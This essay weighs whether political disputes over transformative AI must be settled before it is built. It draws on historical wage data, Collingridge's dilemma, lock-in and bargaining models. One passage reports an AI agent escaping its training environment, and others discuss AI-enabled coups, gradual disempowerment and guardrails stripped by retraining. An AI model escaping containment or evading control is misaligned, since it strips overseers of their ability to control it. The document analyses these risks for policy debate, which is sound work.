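# Must political conflicts be settled before powerful technologies are built, and who should be consulted?

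## What does it mean to settle political conflicts before building a technology?

A prior settlement is an agreement, made before a technology exists, on who will gain from it, bear its risks and control it. People have called for such agreements on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and other powerful technologies. In 2025 and 2026 the argument has mostly been about artificial intelligence. Some writers, including Brian Tomasik, argue that societies should deal with their political conflicts before anyone builds the most powerful systems. Others answer that people will die because of the delay, that rivals will not wait, or that the conflicts will be easier to resolve afterwards.

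Most of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is a stricter term for AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. A system that did most office work cheaply, at the level of an ordinary employee, would probably be transformative but not superintelligent.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Earlier definitions were more ambitious. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Nielsen (2024) quotes this phrase in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and points out that people disagree about what those values are, sometimes even with themselves. The narrower definition is useful because it separates a technical problem from a political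 one. Even if an AI system followed its instructions perfectly, people could still fight over who gives them.

### Order and participation

Calls to put politics first mix two questions: whether agreement must come before the technology, and who takes part in that agreement. Early agreement and public consultation can each happen without the other. Two governments could sign a secret treaty dividing the gains of superintelligence before either of them trained anything, and their citizens might learn of it years later. A company could survey the public every month while building as fast as it can.

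A middle position is to work through political conflicts while building the technology. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has held this position for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted "public consultation for major decisions" and a series of gradually stronger models, released so that people could work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, takes much the same position. Everyone should share in the gains and people should decide the path collectively, while the company keeps building.

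Critics object to building the technology first and settling the politics later. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI needs to be under "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that no one had voted for the race to build AGI. Both appeal to democracy, but Amodei is talking about control over a technology that companies are already building, while Lovely wants to know who approved building it.

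### What the conflicts are about

A distributional dispute is a conflict over who receives the gains of a technology and who bears its costs and risks. One example is a dispute over the income from automated work. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that wages have always been more evenly spread than income from capital. If AI replaces most human labour, the money employers now pay workers would go to whoever owns the machines, and inequality would grow unless something else changed.

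Technologies also distribute risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, she bears part of that risk without having agreed to it, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to part of the benefit if things go well. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, gives a more everyday example. Data centres' electricity demand rose 17 percent worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, and Daly wants residents to have a say when a company proposes a data centre near them.

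A governance dispute is a conflict over who decides whether to build a technology and how to use it. One example is a dispute over who may order a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. At present, company executives mostly make that decision. Daly cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which industry accounts for more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025.

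Bostrom and colleagues rightly treat the two kinds of dispute, allocation and process, under separate headings, because settling one doesn't settle the other. A single benevolent owner of superintelligence could pay everyone on Earth a generous income but let nobody else decide anything, while a world parliament with full control over AI could vote to leave most people poor.

### How much has to be agreed

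The demand to settle political conflicts before building a technology has three versions, which differ in strength, and a critic can easily attack one when the defender means another.

In its strongest form, the requirement is that people resolve all their major conflicts over a technology before building it. Few serious authors, if any, defend this. Bostrom and colleagues describe the distribution of wealth, status and power as subject to "perennial political struggle". No society has ever met the requirement, so imposing it would amount to a permanent ban, and anyone who wants such a ban can argue for it directly.

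A weaker demand is that people agree on a few points and leave the old disputes unsettled. Bostrom and colleagues ask for universal benefit, meaning that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives gets some share. They also ask for "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity), meaning that at least a sliver of the new wealth should go to causes that are cheap to satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes except on grounds of cost. People who disagree bitterly about equality might still accept that. Suppose a state became so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. The choice between giving nothing and giving 0.1 percent would then matter far more than the choice between giving 1 percent and giving 10.

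MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect aligned superintelligence to solve some of the problems that rapid progress would bring. But they argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They would also start early on rights for digital beings and property claims in space.

Holden Karnofsky's list, in the Cold Takes essay *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, overlaps with theirs. It includes advance deals between countries to share resources or territory, principles for the treatment of digital minds, and policies likely to survive a period of very fast change. Karnofsky says he does not know whether anyone could enforce a deal between countries, and he doubts that a basic income would be easier to pass today than after mass unemployment had arrived. There is little reason to hurry to settle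 any item on such a list if people could settle it just as easily later, with more information.

The weakest demand is only for an agreed way of deciding. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, that would represent all of humanity and stay independent of AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would have the assembly set the speed of development, and leaves open what it would choose. OpenAI's "public consultation" is weaker, since a company can consult people and then ignore them. Bostrom and colleagues have in mind a different procedure, one that can make and carry out global decisions quickly, or one that can slow the technology down until slower institutions catch up.

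Agreeing on a procedure is often easier than agreeing on outcomes, but the parties can guess which procedures favour them. A body with one seat per country might well reach a different decision about the same training run than a body with seats allocated by population, so some of the original conflict returns as a dispute over how to allocate seats.

### Research, development and deployment

A requirement to settle political conflicts first also has to apply to a particular stage of the work. Research means working out how a technology could function. Development means building a working version, which for AI centres on the training run, and deployment means putting that version to use. A society could require agreement before any of these stages, and the drawbacks would be very different at each.

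Few people want to stop research. Russell wrote in 2014 that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he thought such regulation would be infeasible and misdirected. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on development and makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting it. Daly's example of a teacher deciding whether an AI tool belongs in the classroom is about deployment. OpenAI distinguished more stages in 2023. It thought independent review might at some point have to precede new training runs, and it favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a run, release a model or withdraw one already in use.

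Unlike many products, AI can be dangerous before it is deployed, so a rule about public release can come too late. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it.

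The income from automated work, however, hardly exists until companies deploy the systems. So how early a dispute needs to be settled depends on what it is about. People who want a say over the risk need it before a dangerous training run, while those who want a share of the money can wait longer, if they will still have enough power to insist on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

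Both halves of the dilemma appear in the AI debate. OpenAI appealed to the ignorance half in 2023, when it argued that most expert predictions had been wrong so far and that this made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". It proposed learning from systems in use. Supporters of prior settlement appeal to the other half, arguing that firms and governments that have come to depend on a technology will resist changes to it. With AI, some of them fear not just cost and delay but lock-in, a worse outcome in which an early distribution of power or choice of values becomes very hard to change.

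The dilemma affects some settlements more than others. A detailed plan for taxing automated firms requires facts about those firms that nobody has yet, while a promise that everyone will get some share requires hardly any. People who have agreed on a procedure can take new facts into account as they arrive, which is probably the best argument for asking only for a procedure.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. By the same reasoning, many small units of production are easier to change than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its giant data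 centres and few leading developers, looks uncomfortably like the second arrangement.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma itself. They doubt that its three underlying assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, still hold. For AI, the assumption about power seems the weakest. Early steering requires someone who is able to steer, and there may be no such party among rival companies and states. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the tension between knowledge and control as more than a problem of timing. On that view, uncertainty may persist long after a technology has spread, and waiting would not reliably resolve it.

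### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a third option besides going ahead and waiting, which he calls differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. Nielsen quotes two versions of the definition. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, and in 2019 of slowing their "development", which is an earlier stage.

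In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls a general halt to research a "non-starter". He thinks narrow restraint can make sense, for example with a laser method of enriching uranium that would make bombs easier to build while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly. Such restraint can make sense, he argues, even if humanity will eventually build everything it can, because the order and timing of inventions matter. Vaccines are more useful if they arrive before the engineered disease. Timing also determines what sort of society receives an invention, and if societies are slowly getting better at handling dangerous technologies, a delayed technology will arrive in a society better able to handle it.

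That last point brings the principle close to prior settlement, since a delay can also leave time for politics. Some inventions might even help with the politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions early, so that these are in wide use before the most rapid progress begins. *Differential technology development*, a working paper that turns the idea into a principle for governments, starts with a familiar use of the method, giving priority to low-emission technologies to reduce the risks of climate change.

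It is hard to sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones. A missile shield looks protective, yet many analysts of the Cold War thought an American one would make a first strike more tempting. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, that individuals could carry out alone, while other people count geoengineering among the defences against climate change. Nielsen collects several such cases. In one, Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, though few people today would call superintelligence a protective technology.

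Nielsen adds that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which shifts power towards those who understand it. Someone has to decide which technologies to slow and which to speed up, and who that should be is a governance dispute. Bostrom, citing Collingridge, admits that applying the principle is a difficult strategic task. Differential development can make the choice between building and waiting less stark, but it doesn't remove the need for political argument.

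### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The people building the most capable AI systems now say that the political questions are open. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, presented the future as a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. On 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and wrote that society must decide what those limits should be. As Constantin notes, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Two months earlier, at a White House lunch on 29 September, AI executives and President Trump had signed a "morally binding" commitment. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it leaves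 audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Many Americans want firmer measures. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could come first.

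## Why do some people hold that the politics must come first?

The case for putting politics first is about what happens when a technology works as intended. A pause for safeguards, by contrast, could be a purely technical demand to wait until the systems are reliable and then carry on. Supporters of putting politics first use several arguments with different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

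### Power goes to those who already have it

The oldest argument comes from an exchange in the 1920s. *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923), gave a mostly hopeful account of what science would do for human life. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical. "Science enables the holders of power to realize their purposes more fully", he wrote. Before the telegraph, for example, an ambassador often had to act without waiting for orders. Afterwards the government at home could direct everything, and railways could carry troops to anyone who disobeyed. Russell thought the purposes of those then in power were mostly bad, so he concluded that science, for the time being, did harm.

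Haldane had partly answered this in advance. He thought applied science tends to "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", at which point ordinary people put an end to them. He believed the inventors who had made war so terrible had done more for international government than centuries of idealists. He admitted that it might take another world war or two to convince the majority, and that civilisation might have to wait a couple of thousand years for its next chance, though he considered that no time at all to a student of geology.

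Russell's premises can support a call to settle politics first, but he did not conclude that scientists should wait for a political agreement. His only solid hope was for something closer to conquest than to consent, in which one group, perhaps the United States, would come to dominate the world and then soften its rule once it felt secure.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson gave a less gloomy version in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* and restated it in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Workers gain from a new technology, they argue, if it makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Higher output per worker guarantees neither. Suppose a mill replaces nine of its ten weavers with machines. Output per worker rises sharply, but the mill may have no use for another weaver, and wages depend on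 what another weaver would add. Johnson told MIT News that earlier automation had come with new tasks for people and "sufficient countervailing power in society". The reviewer in Noahpinion's *Book review* was not convinced that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. That objection concerns the technological condition, but the case for settling politics first depends on the condition about power.

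### What happened to British workers

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the standard test case. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share more than doubled.

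Other economic historians dispute these numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of output per worker over the same sixty years at 38 or 39 percent. He also shows that the wage figure is uncertain, since Allen's own price index gives a rise of 18 percent and two more recent estimates give 35 and 46.5 percent. By his calculation, labour's share rose slightly between 1800 and 1860, from about 56 to 60 percent, rather than falling. The share going to profits also rose, while the share going to landlords fell.

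That detail complicates Russell's argument. Landowners had dominated British politics in the eighteenth century, but the machines enriched factory owners, who then gained a political voice of their own. Power went to the people who owned the machines, whether or not they had ruled before. If AI follows the same pattern, developers and their investors need watching at least as much as governments do.

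Economists also disagree about why wages lagged. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes the lag to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Allen thinks that the new machines raised the demand for capital, that owners reinvested their growing profits, and that wages caught up once the country had accumulated enough capital. Neither explanation makes politics the main cause. Allen's also implies that dividing the gains more evenly at the start might have delayed the rise in wages, because he thinks high profits paid for the growth that later raised them.

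There is much less doubt that the handloom weavers, who mostly wove cotton at home, became poorer. Their trade had boomed when machine spinning made yarn cheap. Then power looms spread. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Real wages in the cotton factories also fell, by about 10 percent, even though the industry was one of the most inventive in the country. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, while the authorities let factory owners agree not to hire one another's former workers.

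Critics of prior settlement can reply that the political remedies came after the machines, and partly because of them. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, passed a factory law with inspectors to enforce it in 1833, and widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Distress gave people a reason to organise. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) finds that threshing machines were an important cause of the rural riots of the 1830s, and that there was less rioting where workers could find other jobs. Critics can also reply that nobody in 1760 could have drafted the Factory Act of 1833, because there were hardly any factories to regulate.

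This is roughly what Haldane predicted, and it counts heavily against the idea that a fair outcome requires a complete agreement in advance. But Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity spread widely only after about 1850, too late for someone who had taken up weaving in 1800. Votes have not always been enough either. Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021) describes the same combination of flat average real wages and rising wage inequality in Britain and the United States after 1970, when almost every adult in both countries could vote.

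The British reforms also depended on two conditions that advanced AI might remove. The losers had decades to organise, and the winners still needed workers.

### Leads that become permanent

Those who fear lock-in doubt that a bad distribution of power could be corrected later. They argue that AI could speed up growth so much that a small head start turns into overwhelming superiority, and that a group with such an advantage could make its position permanent. If so, everyone else would have to put binding limits on the leader while its lead is still small.

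MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect of a head start with a toy model in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), which is faster than exponential growth because the growth rate keeps rising. Two groups follow this curve, but one is a full period ahead, so its economy at time t is e^((t+1)²). The leader's economy is therefore e^(2t+1) times the size of the follower's. That is e³, or about 20 times, at t = 1 and e⁵, or about 150 times, at t = 2.

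Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal. The table gives the leader's economy as a multiple of the follower's.

| Time | Growth e^(t²), one period ahead | Growth e^t, one period ahead | Growth e^(t²), a tenth of a period ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| t = 1 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.23 |
| t = 2 | 148 | 2.7 | 1.51 |

With ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays 2.7 times as large however long the race lasts. The size of the head start matters just as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their leader one full period ahead, which is the time in which the follower's economy first grows 2.7-fold. Their leader therefore starts with a large lead, an economy almost three times as big as the follower's. If the leader is only a tenth of a period ahead, it does not become 20 times larger until about t = 15. By then both economies would have grown by a factor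 with more than ninety digits, which is physically impossible. A lead of a few months between AI developers would therefore produce this kind of dominance only if the economy were also multiplying within months.

The model also leaves out copying, trade and theft, any of which could help a follower catch up, and it sets no limit on growth. If growth eventually reaches physical limits, the follower reaches them a little later and the two end up equal, unless the leader has used the interval to prevent that.

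MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways a leader might do that. It could sign exclusive deals for rare earth minerals, build solar farms in space or on the high seas where the law is unclear, file huge numbers of patents, or rewrite international rules while it has the influence. To keep power afterwards, it could use AI for surveillance and lie detection, and rely on AI supporters whose values never drift. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy a text exactly, and a government that ran on AI could copy its officials in the same way.

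Nobody knows whether a regime like that would be permanent. On this argument, though, even a modest chance of permanence would justify a good deal of preparation, especially as people will bargain more fairly before they know who the leader will be.

### When employers and rulers stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control more slowly, without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments have served ordinary people tolerably well partly because they relied on those people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces these contributions, much of the pressure to serve people disappears, and whatever people have not secured by then will depend on others' goodwill.

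David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, came to see the economic half of this. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, as Acemoglu and Johnson recount, he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work.

The political half is about force. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with a loyal army of drones and robots would no longer face that risk. They add that automated forces might also make coups easier, since whoever took over the software would control the army. Companies at the technological frontier might be able to build such a force themselves.

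One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners live largely on income that other people produce, but politicians court them because they vote and because courts enforce their claims. But somebody has to carry out the courts' rulings. If machines did the policing, a pension would be only as safe as the arrangements for deciding who commanded the machines.

A second objection is that automation has usually created new work. AI that could do most jobs might still leave some that only people could do, and wages in those jobs might rise. How much this would help workers depends on how complete the automation is. But the handloom weavers lost their bargaining power long before they lost their jobs. Between 1806 and 1820, their number rose from about 184,000 to 240,000, while their real earnings fell by more than half. A government that waited for mass unemployment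 before acting might find that workers had already lost most of their influence.

The argument is therefore mainly about timing. Voters who want a guaranteed income, or a law on who may command automated police, have more to bargain with now than they might have later. Karnofsky, however, doubts that a basic income would be any easier to pass today than after the jobs have gone. Both could be right, since people may feel the least need to use their bargaining power when they have the most of it.

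### An obedient AI, seen from outside

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might give everyone except its owners reason to fear it. It says that building AGI puts other people's lives at risk without their consent, and that even if it goes well, the AI will impose its creator's values on people who reject them. Many of those people, and some states with nuclear weapons, may therefore use violence to stop it.

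The essay describes someone about to press a button that launches an aligned AGI. Each of the world's eight billion people files past, hears a calm explanation of what will happen, and receives a gun with permission to shoot. The essay suggests that the person at the button would be dead before the hundredth visitor. That number is a guess, but people have often valued a religion or a nation above their own lives, and the owners of an aligned AGI might threaten both.

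One commenter on the essay objected that much the same could be said of industrialisation. If one company's AGI served only that company, another could sell one that served its customers, and most people would buy that. Worse, if every technical advance by a rival counted as aggression, everyone would have a pretext for preemptive war. But the commenter agreed that where other people have good reasons not to use AI in their armies, a rival who goes ahead may later be able to attack them when they have no defence.

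The essay's author replied that the argument was mostly about sudden, winner-takes-all scenarios and that a slower transition would be less dramatic. The argument therefore depends on much the same assumption about speed as the head-start model. If several countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time, an aligned AI in one of them looks more like a familiar kind of military advance, though still a dangerous one.

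Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a different reason why alignment will not protect outsiders. He thinks the danger comes from the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, because the same deep understanding of nature that produces cures can also produce weapons. Guardrails on one company's model help little if other people can remove them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, an agreement would have to cover anyone who could obtain and retrain a powerful model, as well as the leading developers.

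### Wisdom before capability

Developers who fear a rival's AI have a reason to hurry, and when they hurry they build whatever will win. Brian Tomasik wants to reduce that pressure. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, last revised 2015), he argues that a slower and more thoughtful world would give almost every set of values a better chance. Developers with more time could compromise with one another and take more precautions. Since technology now advances faster than the wisdom to use it, he wants philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation to advance first.

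Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named the principle, and they wanted work that reduces risk to outpace work that increases it. It is broader than Bostrom's differential technological development, which compares one technology with another. Tomasik would count a better theory of ethics or a stronger international institution as the right kind of progress. His priority is to reduce suffering, including in computer programs that might be conscious, but he presents the plan as one that people with other priorities could support.

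Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so quickly that they were on the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of political and moral learning, and he thinks they would have made worse decisions. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

He acknowledges that economic growth, which speeds up technology, may also promote trade, democracy and tolerance. He says richer societies may well be wiser, but what matters is whether a given increase in wealth brings more wisdom when it comes slowly, and he does not claim to know. He also worries that if only careful people slow down, careless people will win the race. If the United States slowed down and China did not, he guesses that the harm from China's lead would be small compared with the benefit of slower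 technology worldwide. He made that guess more than a decade ago, and it concerns the most disputed point in the debate.

The argument also relies on institutions continuing to improve. Tomasik calls the historical trend almost monotonic, meaning it hardly ever reverses, but the twentieth century gives reason to doubt this. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. If the discovery had been due in 1928, a ten-year delay would have moved it from a fairly peaceful decade to the eve of a world war. Delay helps only if people use the time well, and Tomasik himself mentions the risk of another cold war.

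There is better evidence that speed damages judgement in a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the decisions over the Cuban missile crisis, as saying that a 24-hour deadline would have led the American government to take a far riskier course. They calculate that the crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. They also compare rapid technological change to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This supports giving decision-makers time when they need it, which is a more modest aim than delaying a technology until society is wise.

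Some lessons, too, come only from experience. Nielsen says the usual method is to allow innovation and fix problems as they appear, and he thinks it has worked for thousands of inventions. Governments dealt with the hole in the ozone layer this way, through the Montreal Protocol. But he worries that the method requires progress slow enough for institutions to adapt. Even experts can misjudge a new technology. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that, speaking as an expert in explosives, he believed the atomic bomb would never go off.

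### How much agreement each argument requires

None of these arguments requires people to settle all their conflicts over AI first, except perhaps an extreme reading of the one about aggression. Russell's argument, as Acemoglu and Johnson put it, supports an agreed procedure. People need votes, unions and courts they can use once they know what the technology has done to them. Most of the detailed rules can come later, as the factory laws did.

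The lock-in argument supports early agreement only on the few moves that nobody could undo. These might include claiming exclusive rights to resources in space or taking sole command of an automated army. Ordinary tax rates can wait, since a later government can change them, and many other disputes may be able to wait too.

Gradual disempowerment is also a reason to secure a few firm guarantees, above all political rights that no owner of AI can take away and an income that does not depend on work. But the deadline is different, because people need these guarantees before their labour and cooperation lose their value, which could be some years after the first transformative systems appear. Someone who accepts only this argument could let development continue during the negotiations.

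Tomasik argues for better institutions but says little about how to divide the gains, so his argument supports a procedure and enough delay to build one. The argument about aggression is the hardest to satisfy. If everyone can threaten force, everyone has a veto, which in practice means a ban. The essay more or less accepts this and recommends building specialised tools instead of AGI. A weaker reading would require agreement only among the states that could attack a data centre or start a war, on terms that assured each of them that the others' AI would not be used to rule it.

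## Can the gains be divided before anyone knows who will win?

Two rivals who could each win a race have a reason to agree to share the prize, but that reason disappears once one of them has won. This is part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for early action in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They suggest that the United States and China could agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each should accept because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of getting everything.

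The argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, status or natural abilities. Rawls's veil was imaginary, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody today is sure who will build advanced AI, or where, or when. They see this uncertainty as a reason for something like insurance. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and power seems to work the same way. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of having no power.

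### How much each side would accept

Suppose two parties are racing, the winner takes everything, and each party's utility (the value it places on an outcome) is the square root of its share. Winning is then worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so a 20 percent chance of winning is worth 0.2 on average. A guaranteed 20 percent share is worth more, about 0.45. A guaranteed 4 percent share is worth 0.2, so a party with a 20 percent chance of winning should settle for any guaranteed share above 4 percent.

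In general, a party that wins with probability p values the race at p. It prefers a guaranteed share s if √s is greater than p, or equivalently if s is greater than p². A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning accepts any share above 49 percent, and its rival, with a 30 percent chance, accepts any share above 9 percent. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the leader between 49 and 91 percent.

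| Leader's chance of winning | Leader accepts at least | Rival accepts at least | Leader's share in a deal that suits both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% to 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 49% to 91% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 81% to 99% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 98.01% to 99.99% |

The range of possible deals covers 2p(1 − p) of the prize, where p is the leader's chance of winning. The range is half the prize in an even race and shrinks towards zero as one side pulls ahead. The rival can get at most 51 percent of the prize when the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and at most 1.99 percent when that chance is 99 percent.

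A leader that dislikes risk as much as the example assumes should sign early rather than wait for those better terms, because a 70 percent chance of winning still leaves a 30 percent chance of losing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same thing to happen inside countries. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could form such a group, those people will have more reason and more power to resist the rule.

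### When there is nothing to agree on

The result depends heavily on the assumption of square-root utility. If a party's utility is linear, so that twice the share is always twice as good, it values a guaranteed share no more than a gamble with the same expected share. If both parties have linear utility and the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, the leader demands at least 70 percent and the rival at least 30. The only split both would accept is then 70/30, which leaves neither better off than racing. If only the leader's utility is linear, splits that give it 70 to 91 percent still work, because the more cautious rival will accept as little as 9 percent to avoid the gamble.

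Bostrom and colleagues make their claim about typical individuals, but the people who lead a race for superintelligence may not be typical. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life gets little from the second half of the world's wealth, while someone who wants to spread one ideology as far as possible may value it as much as the first half. In their 20 percent example, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that governments are more like the person who wants comfort, which is plausible but not obvious.

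Overconfidence, which is likely among company founders and generals, can also prevent a deal. With square-root utility, two parties who each put their own chances of winning at 70 percent will each demand 49 percent of the gains, so a split is just possible. If both say 80 percent, each demands 64 percent and no split can satisfy them. The limit for two equally confident parties is about 71 percent each. Parties with linear utility fail to agree as soon as their estimates add up to more than 100 percent.

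The risk of a shared disaster might still make a deal possible. Suppose that racing carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and that an agreement would remove the risk. The two parties who each put their chances of winning at 80 percent, if there is no disaster, now value the race at only 0.64. Each would accept 41 percent of the gains, so they can agree. Even a leader who is 99 percent sure of beating its rival if there is no disaster would accept about 63 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about abundance. If the world needs cooperation to reach enormous wealth safely, a country could get more from a share of that wealth than it should expect from trying to take it all. Fear of a shared disaster may be a more lasting basis for a deal than ignorance about the winner, since it can persist until the dangerous work is over.

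### People with no chance of winning

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in Azerbaijan. She has no chance of winning the race, so in the example above she would accept any share at all. But the contenders could divide everything between themselves without asking her, so their bargain need not protect anyone outside the race.

So Bostrom and colleagues need another reason to include her, and they base their case for universal benefit on the risk that others impose on her. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider paying people for exposure to danger, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm, as when it kills them. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without rewarding them for benefits that go to other people, could discourage useful experiments.

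They also want continuity, meaning enough order for people to make and rely on agreements while the winner is still unknown, and no more upheaval in wealth and power than necessary. Upheaval can take the form of concentration, where a few people end up with more, or what they call permutation, where the ranking changes and people who are rich now may become poor. Permutation gives the rich their own reason to insure, because investors cannot buy into every secretive start-up, and by the time they notice a valuable new kind of asset, much of the gain may have gone to someone else.

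A promise to share would cost little at first and could be worth a great deal later. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that paying everyone alive a basic income of $40,000 a year with 5 percent of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who expects a doubling every year or even every month once machines can do what people do.

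They want a process that can make global decisions quickly and that lets someone impose drastic measures if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. These are nonbinding criteria for judging a plan.

### What would make the winner pay?

Suppose the rivals in the 70–30 race agree to split the prize 70–30 as well, and the leader wins. Keeping the promise would leave it with a utility of 0.84 instead of 1. Unless breaking the promise would lower its utility by more than 0.16, it has no selfish reason to share. A rival who foresees this will not give up the race in exchange for the promise. This commitment problem can prevent a bargain that both sides want.

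The less the rival trusts the leader to keep its promise, the larger the share of the gains it must be promised before it will stop racing. With full trust, it needs 9 percent. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the leader will keep its promise, it needs 25 percent. If it thinks the chance is about 42 percent, it needs 51 percent, which is the most the leader would give. With any less trust than that, they can't reach a deal.

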